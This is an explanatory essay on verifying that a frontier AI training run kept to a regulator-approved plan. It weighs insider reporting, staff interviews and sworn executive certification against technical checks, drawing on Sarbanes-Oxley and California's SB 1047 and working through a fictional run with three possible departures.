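# Insider reports and sworn certification as evidence that an AI training run followed its approved plan

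## What a reviewer needs to know about a finished training run

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system near the limit of what current technology can do. A handful of companies build these models, in training runs that use thousands of specialised chips for months. An outside reviewer, such as a government agency, could govern this work by approving a plan for each run before it begins. When the run ended, the reviewer would have to judge whether the company had kept to the plan. Technical checks are the obvious way to do this, but where they are weak, the reviewer depends on employees who might report a breach and executives who might certify, under threat of a penalty, that there was none.

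No law in force requires a developer to get a training plan approved, so the question is partly about future rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions that a future agreement might require international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Much of the evidence about reports and signatures comes from existing AI laws that do not require approval, and from finance, industry and arms control.

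### How developers train a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine which word it produces next. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or word fragment) in an enormous amount of text, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The arithmetic is simple, but training requires a huge amount of it. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ additions and multiplications, and that of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 at almost 10²⁷. This count of operations, called *compute*, is the usual measure of a run's size.

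A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training". In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the training process shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

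Most companies keep their training recipes secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the one for its small open model OLMo 2 1B. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. Pretraining covers 4 trillion tokens, and a "mid-training" stage adds 50 billion more. Fine-tuning follows, then a stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers, then two stages of reinforcement learning, the first on mathematics and instruction-following and the second on mathematics alone. A second reinforcement learning stage is thus an ordinary step, which an engineer might add to raise a disappointing score. It can still matter a good deal, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

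### The approved plan, and a fictional run

An approved plan fixes a training run's compute, data, stages and safeguards before the run starts. *Training conformity* means that the finished run matched the plan in every respect that mattered to the approval. A *departure* is a material difference between the run and the plan, whether deliberate or accidental. Only material differences count because no large run goes exactly as planned. Chips fail, engineers restart from a saved copy, and total compute rises slightly.

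Suppose a reviewer has approved a plan with three terms. The run may use up to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The training data must exclude the virology papers on a list, because the reviewer fears the model could help someone make a pathogen. Training must end with a single stage of reinforcement learning.

This run is large by the standards of late 2026, but not a record. It used about fourteen times as much compute as GPT-4 and a third as much as GPT-6 Astra. That is three times the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose remarks were reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

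Even the plainest term, the ceiling on compute, needs a definition. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) had to add that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. A reply distinguishes 8-bit from 16-bit operations, because chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast. If a plan said only "3 × 10²⁶ operations", a developer could exceed the limit on one way of counting and stay within it on another. We assume that the fictional plan counts every stage and names the number format.

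Three departures are possible.

- **More compute.** The run uses 60% more than the plan allows, or 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations.
- **Excluded data.** The virology papers go into the training data after all.
- **An extra stage.** After the approved reinforcement learning stage, the developer runs a second one and does not declare it.

The first may be easier to hide than it sounds, because the excess is only 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or between eight and nine times the compute used to train GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete over 20 such runs a month, and expected the largest site to have double that capacity within a year. One data centre could therefore carry out the whole overrun in less than two weeks. The advantage gained is also modest. Epoch AI, a research group that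 tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a 60% increase equals three and a half months of growth.

### Three claims to confirm

After a training run, the developer gives the reviewer an account of it. The reviewer may want to confirm that the account is true and complete, and that the developer applied the safeguards the plan required. These checks are adapted from a scheme that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes for treaties between states. In that scheme, a verifier checks that declared uses of computing power are accurate, that those uses have the required properties, and that there are no large undeclared uses.

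The claims can fail separately. A developer that used 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations and declared 3 × 10²⁶ has made a false declaration. If it had declared the higher figure, the declaration would be true but the run would still breach the plan, a case that Baker and colleagues call honest but non-compliant. If the account omits the extra reinforcement learning stage, every sentence in it may be accurate, and checking the declared stages will not reveal the omission. The virology papers are a different problem, because the developer may have run the required filter, believed that it worked and said so in good faith.

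### Why the finished model is not enough

The weights hold information about how they were trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, notes that a run's weights are almost entirely determined by its data, the order of the data and the run's settings. Given a complete record of these, called a "training transcript", a reviewer could repeat the run and check whether it produced the same weights. But this would take as much computation as the original run, here another 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The transcript could also be false. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) points out that a developer could easily forge one by claiming that the run *began* with the final weights, since reproducing them would then require no training. The reviewer therefore has to restrict which training histories are acceptable and check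 that the reported one meets the restriction.

Testing a model's behaviour does not establish whether its training run followed the approved plan. A tester may find that the model helps with dangerous requests, but as Baker and colleagues note, this does not show whether the developer's safeguards were too weak or someone later trained them away.

All three departures are hard to detect from the model alone. A reviewer can tell from the weights how many numbers the model contains, but not how much text it was trained on. Capability is an unreliable guide to compute, because an efficient run within the ceiling and a wasteful run above it could produce much the same model. 凤凰网 reports McCandlish as saying that many recent gains came from better algorithms. The extra stage may not show up in loss, the standard pretraining measure of how well a model predicts text, which Kaplan stresses does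 not depend on reinforcement learning. A reviewer with a saved copy from the end of the approved stage could see that the released weights differ from it, but the developer would have to supply that copy.

Researchers have studied the data question most closely, in work on *membership inference*, which means working out from a model whether a given text was in its training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models to test one of the strongest known methods fairly. They measured the chance that the method ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under ordinary training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7.

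In a cleaner experiment, Banaei and colleagues formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair at random, and repeated OLMo 2's mid-training stage with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the result with the institute's released run, which was identical apart from the swapped passages. For documents that the model had seen once, their main test detected 3.8% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with the released run for comparison. But thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection of documents four times out of five, at a 5% false-alarm rate, and most of the trace remained after post-training.

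That is more useful to the reviewer than the single-document result, since the plan excludes a whole set of papers. But the conditions are demanding, because the reviewer would need similar virology papers that were certainly not in the run and a close comparison model trained without the excluded papers. When the only comparison was the published checkpoint from before mid-training, the number of pairs rose from 13 to 87. At frontier scale, probably only the developer could provide a closer comparison model. The finding also comes from a model with a billion weights, far smaller than any frontier system.

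A reviewer also needs to know what counts as using a paper. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) observes that repetition and near-duplication in ordinary text blur the line between text that was in the training data and text that wasn't. A model may also learn an excluded paper's findings from a review article that paraphrases them closely.

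### Who inside the company would know

Somebody at the company may know things about the run that the weights do not show. To recognise a departure from the plan, an employee needs to know both what happened in the run and what the plan permitted. Often, far more employees know the first than the second. Companies divide the work differently, so what follows is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding.

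The overrun would have the most witnesses. Infrastructure engineers schedule the chips and keep the job running, research leads check its progress daily, and finance staff see the bill. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider also has usage records. Nearly all of these people would know that the run went on longer than expected, but only those who had read the plan, perhaps a few managers and the compliance staff, would know that it had exceeded the plan's limit.

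Only the data team would know about the virology papers, and perhaps only two or three people on it: whoever wrote the filter, whoever assembled the final mixture, and a reviewer of the code. Everyone downstream refers to a dataset by its name and has no reason to open it. If the papers were included by accident, there may be no witness at all. Banaei and colleagues tried carefully to choose documents that OLMo 2 had never seen, but a search of the model's training data still found 156 candidates with overlapping text, which they had to remove. They add that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. A company filtering a far larger collection could miss copies of the excluded papers without anyone noticing.

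The second reinforcement learning stage falls between these. The post-training team would know about it, because its members write the tasks and graders and launch the job. So would the staff who compare successive versions of the model before release. Both groups might well regard the extra stage as routine polishing and never learn that the reviewer had approved only one stage. If safety evaluators tested the model before the extra stage, their results describe a model that the company did not release, and they may be among the last to find out.

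### Evidence and assurance

The reviewer can draw on three sources of evidence. *Insiders* are employees or contractors who may disclose a departure from the plan, within the company or to an authority. *Signatories* are named executives who certify that the run followed the plan and face a legal penalty if they knowingly lie. *Technical records* are traces of the run, such as chip logs, network traffic, power use and saved copies of the weights. For now, the company largely controls all three. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. It says Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access like that of its own risk assessment teams, a voluntary step by one developer.

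None of these sources yields certainty, so the useful question about each is how far it should move the reviewer's judgement. Scher and Thiergart define verification in that spirit, as whatever gives one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules. *Assurance* here has a narrower meaning: the amount by which a piece of evidence should lower the reviewer's probability that an undetected departure occurred. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

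odds of a departure after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing this evidence if there was a departure ÷ chance of seeing it if there was none)

How much a clean check should reassure a reviewer depends on how often a run that departed from the plan would also pass it. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 20% probability of a departure, or odds of 1 to 4, and a conforming run always passes. If half of all departures would also pass, a clean result lowers the odds to 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11%. If nine in ten would pass, the probability falls only to about 18%.

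That figure will differ from one departure to another. Power records might be strong evidence about a 60% overrun but almost no evidence about a few thousand virology papers, which use a tiny share of the computation. Baker and colleagues accept this limit in their own scheme, which could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it. They also warn that a developer intent on cheating will choose the violation least likely to be caught, so the chance of detecting a deliberate breach is roughly the chance of detecting that violation. For the fictional run, it could well be training on the virology papers, which has the fewest witnesses.

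## The case for relying on insiders

The case for relying on insiders is that training a frontier model takes hundreds of people, and it is hard for that many people to keep a secret. A company that departs from its plan needs managers to order the change and engineers to carry it out, and any of them might talk. If one person who knows about the change is willing to speak, the reviewer does not have to find it in the weights or the power records.

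Baker and colleagues develop the argument furthest, in their scheme for checking that states comply with treaties. They propose six layers of verification, each a largely separate source of evidence. Three use devices built into AI chips or attached to them. The other three, which they call personnel-based verification, draw on the workforce through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work.

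### How many people know

To gauge the size of that workforce, Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers list as contributors when they publish a model. OpenAI named 287 people for GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. The lists of "core" contributors are shorter, with 85, 222 and 712 names. Each company decides whom to list, so the figures are not a reliable comparison of how many people each model needed. They also leave out many possible witnesses, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. The GPT-4 count omits everyone at Microsoft, which supported the training infrastructure. Some of these unlisted workers may be less free to speak, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whether whistleblower protections cover contractors as a central question.

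The chance that someone reports a departure from the plan depends on how many people know of it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 94% for 287 people, 57% for 85 and 3% for three. The 1% is invented, and colleagues do influence one another, but the calculation still shows that the reviewer should care about the number of people who know of the departure, which may be far smaller than the number who worked on the model. For the virology papers in the fictional run, it might be two or three.

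Hiding a violation can also create new witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do that, and the staff of the one hired would learn of the site. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing also told them that many people at a chipmaker would normally know of a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several sign-offs and physical tests. Similarly, a developer that wanted to fake its compute records would need engineers who understood the monitoring equipment. Insiders can therefore expose attempts to defeat technical checks, as well as provide evidence of their own.

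### Reports, interviews and intelligence work

An interview may reveal a violation even if the employee doesn't intend to blow the whistle. Suppose the reviewer asks four engineers, separately, when the fictional run ended. If the company has lied about the date, all four must remember the false one, and each needs a believable account of what they were doing in the weeks after it. Baker and colleagues think that people who agree to lie may struggle to do so convincingly. They oppose developing better lie detectors for this purpose because governments could abuse them.

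Interviews have a precedent in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at the facilities they visit (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, using informants, intercepted messages or hacking. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. Spying makes sense between rival states, but a regulator would be unlikely to spy on the companies it supervises in its own country. The useful tools for the fictional run are reports and interviews.

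### Ready within a year

Much of the appeal of relying on insiders is practical. Baker and colleagues find that staff-based layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, while a determined cheat could probably evade the chip and sensor layers until research on them is much further along. Scher and Thiergart also give whistleblower programmes and interviews their highest feasibility rating, and estimate that each would take less than a year to design and implement.

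That rating means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle. It does not measure how many violations a programme would catch. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

They also value insiders for their flexibility. A technical check usually tests a narrow claim, such as whether a run stayed below a compute limit, but an employee can judge whether the company kept a loosely worded promise. Suppose the fictional plan also required the developer to "investigate promptly" any sign that the model could help make a pathogen. A power meter could not test that, but the people who saw the warning signs would know whether anyone had followed them up.

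Even so, Scher and Thiergart do not make insiders the main check on an approved plan. In their sketch, an international body would verify that a developer had followed its safety case by re-running parts of the training, or by sending inspectors to read the code if the hardware was not secure enough. Whistleblowers and interviews would serve instead to find AI development outside the safety case when the authorities cannot monitor enough of the world's chips. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well that would work.

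Scher's later paper divides the work in much the same way. He surveys 28 ways to enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best means of finding covert projects. He also considers whistleblowing easy to set up and minimally invasive. For organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, however, he prefers automated methods, such as an AI system that reviews their code. The developer in the fictional run has declared itself, so his argument for whistleblowers applies only in part. It applies best to the second reinforcement learning stage, which is in effect a small covert project inside a declared one.

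### How a programme would work

A hotline alone might not be enough. Wasil, Reed and colleagues made an early case for relying on insiders in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They recommend legal protection, financial rewards and anonymous channels, but warn that a determined violator could physically or digitally stop employees from contacting the authorities. They therefore propose that the authorities regularly interview employees in person, following a loose script. They credit this idea to Baker, and Scher and Thiergart also cite Baker's then unpublished work on whistleblower programmes. These papers therefore agree partly because they share ideas, and the reviewer should not treat their agreement as several independent findings.

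Baker and colleagues describe the full design in an appendix. They write about two states, but the parts also apply to a company and a reviewer. Employees would read what the company has declared about its work, meet the reviewer in person at regular intervals, and disclose only what falls within an agreed scope.

Few employees will have read the plan, but they don't need to if they can read the declaration. A reviewer who has the plan compares it with the declaration and will notice if the company has declared something the plan forbids. If the company has declared something untrue, an employee may notice because it doesn't match what they saw at work. Even an employee who suspects nothing can see that a date is wrong.

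Baker and colleagues describe a low-tech way to arrange this. The company loads the relevant declarations onto an ordinary computer in a supervised room. The employee reads the parts that concern their own work, while representatives of the company and the reviewer stay in the room but cannot see the screen or keyboard. The reviewer may take away only a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The reviewer can then compare hashes to confirm that the company showed its staff the same declaration it submitted officially.

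Alternatively, the reviewer can ask employees for facts that should match the declaration, without showing them the declaration. This makes lying harder, because an employee who wants to protect the company has to know which answer would match.

**Meeting in person.** Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from a camera above the employee's desk or hidden software on their laptop. Baker and colleagues therefore propose having employees visit a building that the verifier controls. The company would have to send all relevant staff from time to time, and every visit would last equally long, so that neither going nor staying late would identify anyone as an informant.

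The company might leave a key witness off the list or send someone else in their place. The reviewer could check for missing names in publications and on social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and compare the size of each team with the industry norm. A stand-in could also reveal the substitution. The largest suppliers, some with around 100,000 employees, could not practically send everyone, so the visits would have to focus on the people most likely to know something.

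To encourage insiders to report, Baker and colleagues suggest training, financial rewards and a workplace culture that treats reporting as legitimate, and for international cases they add asylum. The usual model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million after three whistleblowers revealed that it had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' funds. The whistleblowers received $83 million. Rewards could tempt people to invent allegations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for independently confirmed reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) also favours rewards, along with protection, anonymity and advice for people considering a report.

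### Who could contradict what

Suppose the developer of the fictional model declares that training followed the approved plan and used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, none of the listed virology papers, and a single stage of reinforcement learning. The reviewer invites four groups of staff to visit.

The infrastructure engineers see the dates of the run, the number of chips and the total compute. If a conforming run would have taken 100 days, a run with the 60% overrun would have taken 160 days on the same chips at the same speed. An engineer who was still restarting failed jobs in the fifth month can contradict the declared end date without any calculation. The company could avoid this by moving the excess to another cluster under a different project name, so the reviewer should also show engineers the list of large jobs declared for the clusters they look after. Baker and colleagues include this sort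 of information, the division of compute between projects, among the files a company might load onto the computer.

The post-training team sees the list of training stages. An engineer who spent three weeks writing graders for a second round of reinforcement learning will notice that the list omits it. They can do so without knowing that the plan allowed only one round or thinking that the company did anything wrong.

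Safety evaluators and release staff can help expose the same departure without seeing the declaration. An evaluator knows which saved copy of the model they tested, and a release engineer knows which copy went to customers. If the reviewer asks each for the copy's identifier and the two do not match, someone changed the model after the tests. Neither employee could have discovered this alone. The mismatch does not prove a second training stage, but it gives the reviewer reason to examine what happened between testing and release.

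The data team is the hardest case. If the company declares only that "the listed papers were excluded", perhaps three people could dispute it, and they may sincerely believe it. A more detailed declaration would be easier to contradict because it would contain more facts that somebody can check. If the company had to name every collection of text in the training data and give the date it ran the filter, an engineer who added a batch of scientific articles a week later might notice that the batch is missing from the list, even without knowing that it contains virology papers. But even a detailed declaration would not help if the filter had missed some copies of the listed papers.

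### The worry about trade secrets

Companies can object that the programme would put their valuable training methods at risk. Hundreds of employees would have private appointments with an outside reviewer, and an employee might reveal the methods or the reviewer might press for them.

Baker and colleagues propose narrow limits on what employees may disclose, which the company and the reviewer would agree on in advance. Employees could give a high-level description of a possible violation and enough information for someone to investigate it. They could not hand over models, data or code, except through technology designed to keep that material confidential. The company and the reviewer would also agree on the questions the reviewer may ask. If the reviewer asked anything else, employees could tell the company, so they would act as a check on the reviewer too.

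In the fictional case, a useful report could be as short as "the run went on for two months after the declared end date" or "there was another stage of reinforcement learning". Neither would help a competitor much. The reviewer has already seen the planned compute, data and stages, so such a report would reveal few new secrets. The agreed scope would not physically prevent an employee from saying more, but an employee determined to leak secrets can do so without meeting the reviewer.

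Secrecy inside the company is harder to preserve. Developers often keep teams from learning the details of one another's work, which is one reason to show employees only the declarations about their own work. But an employee can spot an omission only in a list that is supposed to be complete, so a post-training engineer has to see every declared post-training stage, including those that other people ran. The company and the reviewer would have to agree on how much each group may see, and a company with something to hide would argue for showing employees very little.

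### Few accomplices, and loyal ones

The main weakness, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on the "number and loyalty of accomplices". A violator could confine the secret to a small group, vet its members and keep them under watch. Rewards and protections for whistleblowers might not overcome a serious effort like this. Automation could also shrink the group. Interviews have a similar weakness, since they depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected. People loyal enough never to report a departure from the plan might also be able to hide it in an interview, so a reviewer who uses both methods should not count them as two fully independent checks.

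Harack, Trager and colleagues go further in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They accept that access to staff can be useful when the stakes are low, but see "severe limitations" when they are high, because the inspected party can keep witnesses away from the inspectors or employ only people it trusts. They add that a company can credibly describe what a known team did but can hardly show that no other team exists. The reviewer's checks on the list of visitors would reduce this problem, though they would work better for a team of fifty than for two people with an unusual assignment.

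How far the objection applies to the fictional run depends on the opponent. Harack and colleagues, like most advocates of insider programmes, have rival states in mind. A state can threaten a whistleblower's family or close its borders, whereas a company's employees can resign and join a competitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. That makes a large conspiracy at a company less likely, which strengthens the case for insiders on the compute overrun, since many people would have to conceal it. It helps much less with the virology papers, because so few people would know about them that the company would not need to vet anyone.

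Scher suggests that organisations periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each asserting that no prohibited research is under way or planned. A reviewer could ask for similar statements that a training run followed its plan. A company that wanted to lie would then have to involve people outside the guilty team, or persuade them to sign something they had not checked. Scher considers the measure cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The choice of signatories would also matter, since an employee in finance can vouch for the size of the computing bill but would not know what was in the training data.

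## The case for executive certification under penalty

An employee usually sees only one part of a training run. A senior executive may see less of the daily work, but has the authority to question everyone and open every record. Certification under penalty gives the executive a reason to use that authority. It also requires a statement even when nobody comes forward, in which case a whistleblower programme produces nothing.

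The best-known model for executive certification comes from finance. Enron and WorldCom, two large American companies, collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after publishing false accounts, and their top executives said they had not known the accounts were false. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* notes that some regard the act as the most far-reaching securities law since those passed after the 1929 crash.

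### How the Sarbanes-Oxley Act works

Section 302 of *Public Law 107–204* (U.S. Congress, 2002) requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits no material fact whose absence would mislead readers, and fairly presents the company's finances. A similar rule on omissions for training runs would cover an undeclared second stage of reinforcement learning.

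The rest of the certificate concerns *internal controls*, the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate. The officers certify that they are responsible for these controls and have designed them so that material information reaches the officers. They must have evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report and published their conclusions. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in the controls and any fraud, however small, by managers or employees with a significant role in the controls.

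In *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, the words "based on the officer's knowledge" qualify the statements about the report's accuracy but not those about the controls. A chief executive may honestly not know that a distant subsidiary invented its sales, but would almost certainly know whether they had evaluated the controls.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties. The same two officers must attach a written statement that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report *knowing* that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so *wilfully*, the limits rise to $5 million and twenty years. Both offences require knowledge, so an honest mistake is not a crime. The Act does not define "wilfully". In criminal law the word often means that a person also knew they were acting unlawfully,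 but its meaning varies between statutes, and the difference between the two offences is not entirely clear.

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's financial controls in each annual report, and the outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Congress later exempted many smaller companies from the auditor attestation requirement.

The Act also relies on insiders. Section 301 requires the audit committee to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting. The committee's members are directors who may not take consulting fees from the company, so a complaint about the chief executive need not pass through the chief executive's own staff. Section 806 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee punished for reporting can complain to the Department of Labor and win reinstatement and back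 pay. These channels make the signatures more valuable, because an executive who has received a written complaint will struggle to claim ignorance.

If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, section 304 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay their bonuses, and any profit from selling the company's shares, for the twelve months after it first published the false figures. The text does not require that they committed the misconduct or knew about it.

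### How responsibility moves down a company

No chief executive can personally check all the accounts of a large company. Many companies therefore use *sub-certifications*, in which lower-level managers sign statements about their own part of the work before the executive signs for the whole. Sarbanes-Oxley does not explicitly require them, but they are a natural way for executives to meet their duty under section 302 to make sure that information reaches them.

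Suppose a software company sells through regional offices. A sales manager certifies that the quarter's contracts are genuine and that no side agreement lets a customer cancel. The regional controller relies on that statement to certify that the office recorded its revenue in the right quarter. The head of the division signs for all the regions, and the chief financial officer signs for the company. If investigators discover a secret cancellation clause, they can find the lowest false certification and ask whether anyone who signed above it had reason to doubt it.

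Sub-certifications give the executive evidence, but an executive with thirty signed statements on file can also plead good-faith reliance on them without ever having asked a question. The penalties are also uneven, because Section 906 applies to the officers who certify the report. A lower manager who signs falsely is more likely to face dismissal, or prosecution under general fraud law. A reviewer should therefore ask what the executive did besides collecting signatures.

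### Why a signature might help

First, certification makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance. Suppose the reviewer learns, a year after release, that the fictional model went through a second stage of reinforcement learning. Without a certificate, the chief technology officer can say that nobody mentioned it, and the company can say that its engineers thought the stage was routine. If the officer certified that there was only one stage, they either lied or signed without finding out. Only lying is likely to be a crime, but either would be embarrassing, and in either case the certificate identifies a person who must answer for the error.

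A careful executive will want to avoid that position, and so will ask questions before signing. This could uncover departures that a whistleblower programme would miss. Engineers who have not read the plan would not think to report the extra stage, but if the chief technology officer asks them to list everything they did to the model after pretraining, they will probably include it. Certification also takes less courage from a reluctant insider. Someone who would never call a regulator may still refuse to sign a statement they know is false, and the executive then has to deal with the refusal.

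A certificate also replaces a vague duty with a statement that evidence can contradict. If the law only requires a developer to "take reasonable care", a dispute over the compute overrun becomes an argument about what was reasonable. But when an executive has certified that the run used no more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations, investigators can compare that number with the logs and the bills. To convict, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the executive knew the number was wrong, which is often harder than proving that it was wrong.

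The argument assumes that executives fear the penalty enough to check whether the training run followed its plan, and experience in finance gives only mixed support for that. Certification also works best when the rules are specific. An approved plan helps here because the reviewer and the developer have settled its terms before anyone signs the certification.

### The perjury clause in SB 1047

California came close to requiring personal certification from AI developers by law. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others of similar ability. The bill would have required developers to submit an annual certificate of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, to a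 new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

At first the penalty of perjury applied to a different document. Before training, a developer could declare that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in the planned model, which would free it from most of the bill's duties. It had to certify the basis for this forecast under penalty of perjury. By 8 April the California Legislature had added protection for developers who made good-faith errors, provided that they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied.

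On 16 April the California Legislature extended the penalty of perjury to the annual certificate and to another certificate due around the time of release. Executives would now have sworn to what the company had done, including that it had implemented its safety and security protocol as written. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The Legislature kept the sworn annual certificate in its text of 5 June.

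Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), proposed dropping the pre-training exemption, which would also remove the sworn forecast. It kept the penalty of perjury for the annual certificate and added a useful requirement that the signing officer describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed, the tests supporting the certificate and the contact details of any third party they relied on. This addresses the weakness of sub-certifications, because an executive who had only collected signatures would have to say so.

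The same analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained on behalf of a coalition of trade associations that developers would face "potential criminal liability" under requirements that were vague and sometimes technically infeasible. The complaint is partly justified, because many of the bill's duties depended on what was "reasonable", and an executive cannot be sure how a court will read that word. But perjury requires knowingly swearing to something untrue, so an executive who misjudged the standard in good faith should not have been guilty. The objection is weaker still for a plan that states a specific number of operations and a list of papers.

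Wiener nevertheless removed the perjury clause in August. Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. The certificates became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state's Attorney General. The amended bill created no new criminal liability, but existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply.

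The final text of the California bill kept the senior officer's signature and the description of how that officer had verified compliance, alongside an annual outside audit. The main civil penalty applied only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The developer, not the signatory, would have paid up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A false statement about a violation that had not yet hurt anyone might therefore have brought no fine, though the Attorney General could still have sought a court order.

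Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. The veto was not a rejection of sworn certification, because the perjury clause had been removed six weeks earlier. Even if the clause had survived, it would not have specifically covered whether a training run followed an approved plan. SB 1047 did not require the state to approve training runs, so its certificates concerned compliance with the statute and the developer's own protocol.

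### Certification by the company

In 2025 Anthropic suggested a milder version in its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Large developers would have to publish a "secure development framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, a developer would confirm that it had implemented its framework. It would also certify its compliance on a public website.

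The framework would have to name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance, but the proposal does not require that officer or anyone else to sign. It would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance and let the attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations. Companies would have 30 days to correct a violation. California's SB 53 similarly bans false statements by a company about its compliance.

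Certification by a company still produces a statement that evidence can contradict, and publishing it lets every employee compare it with what they saw. But company certification does much less to end deniability, because the fine falls on shareholders and the responsible officer can say that the legal department drafted the statement. The 30-day period also suits some violations better than others. A company can publish a missing document within a month. If it has trained a model on forbidden papers, it can correct its false statement in that time but probably cannot repeat the training, and the proposal does not say whether a correction would be enough.

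### A certificate for the fictional run

A certificate for the fictional run could combine Sarbanes-Oxley's rules on controls with SB 1047's perjury clause and its description of checks. Suppose the chief technology officer must sign it before the company releases the model. An outline of the certificate follows.

1. **Model.** The certificate covers the weights identified by the attached cryptographic hash, and all the training that produced them.
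2. **Compute.** All stages together used no more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations, counted as the plan specifies. The exact total is attached.
3. **Data.** No paper on the exclusion list entered the training data at any stage.
4. **Stages.** Training ended with a single stage of reinforcement learning, and nobody changed the weights afterwards.
5. **Other differences.** An annex lists every other known difference from the plan, including those the company considers immaterial.
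6. **Controls.** The officer is responsible for the procedures that detect departures, and evaluated them within the 90 days before signing.
7. **Checks.** The officer lists the records they read, the people they questioned, the tests they ordered and any third party they relied on.
8. **Concerns.** The officer has passed on to the reviewer every concern that staff raised about whether the run followed the plan, without identifying anyone who asked for anonymity.
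9. **Penalty.** The officer makes these statements under penalty of perjury.

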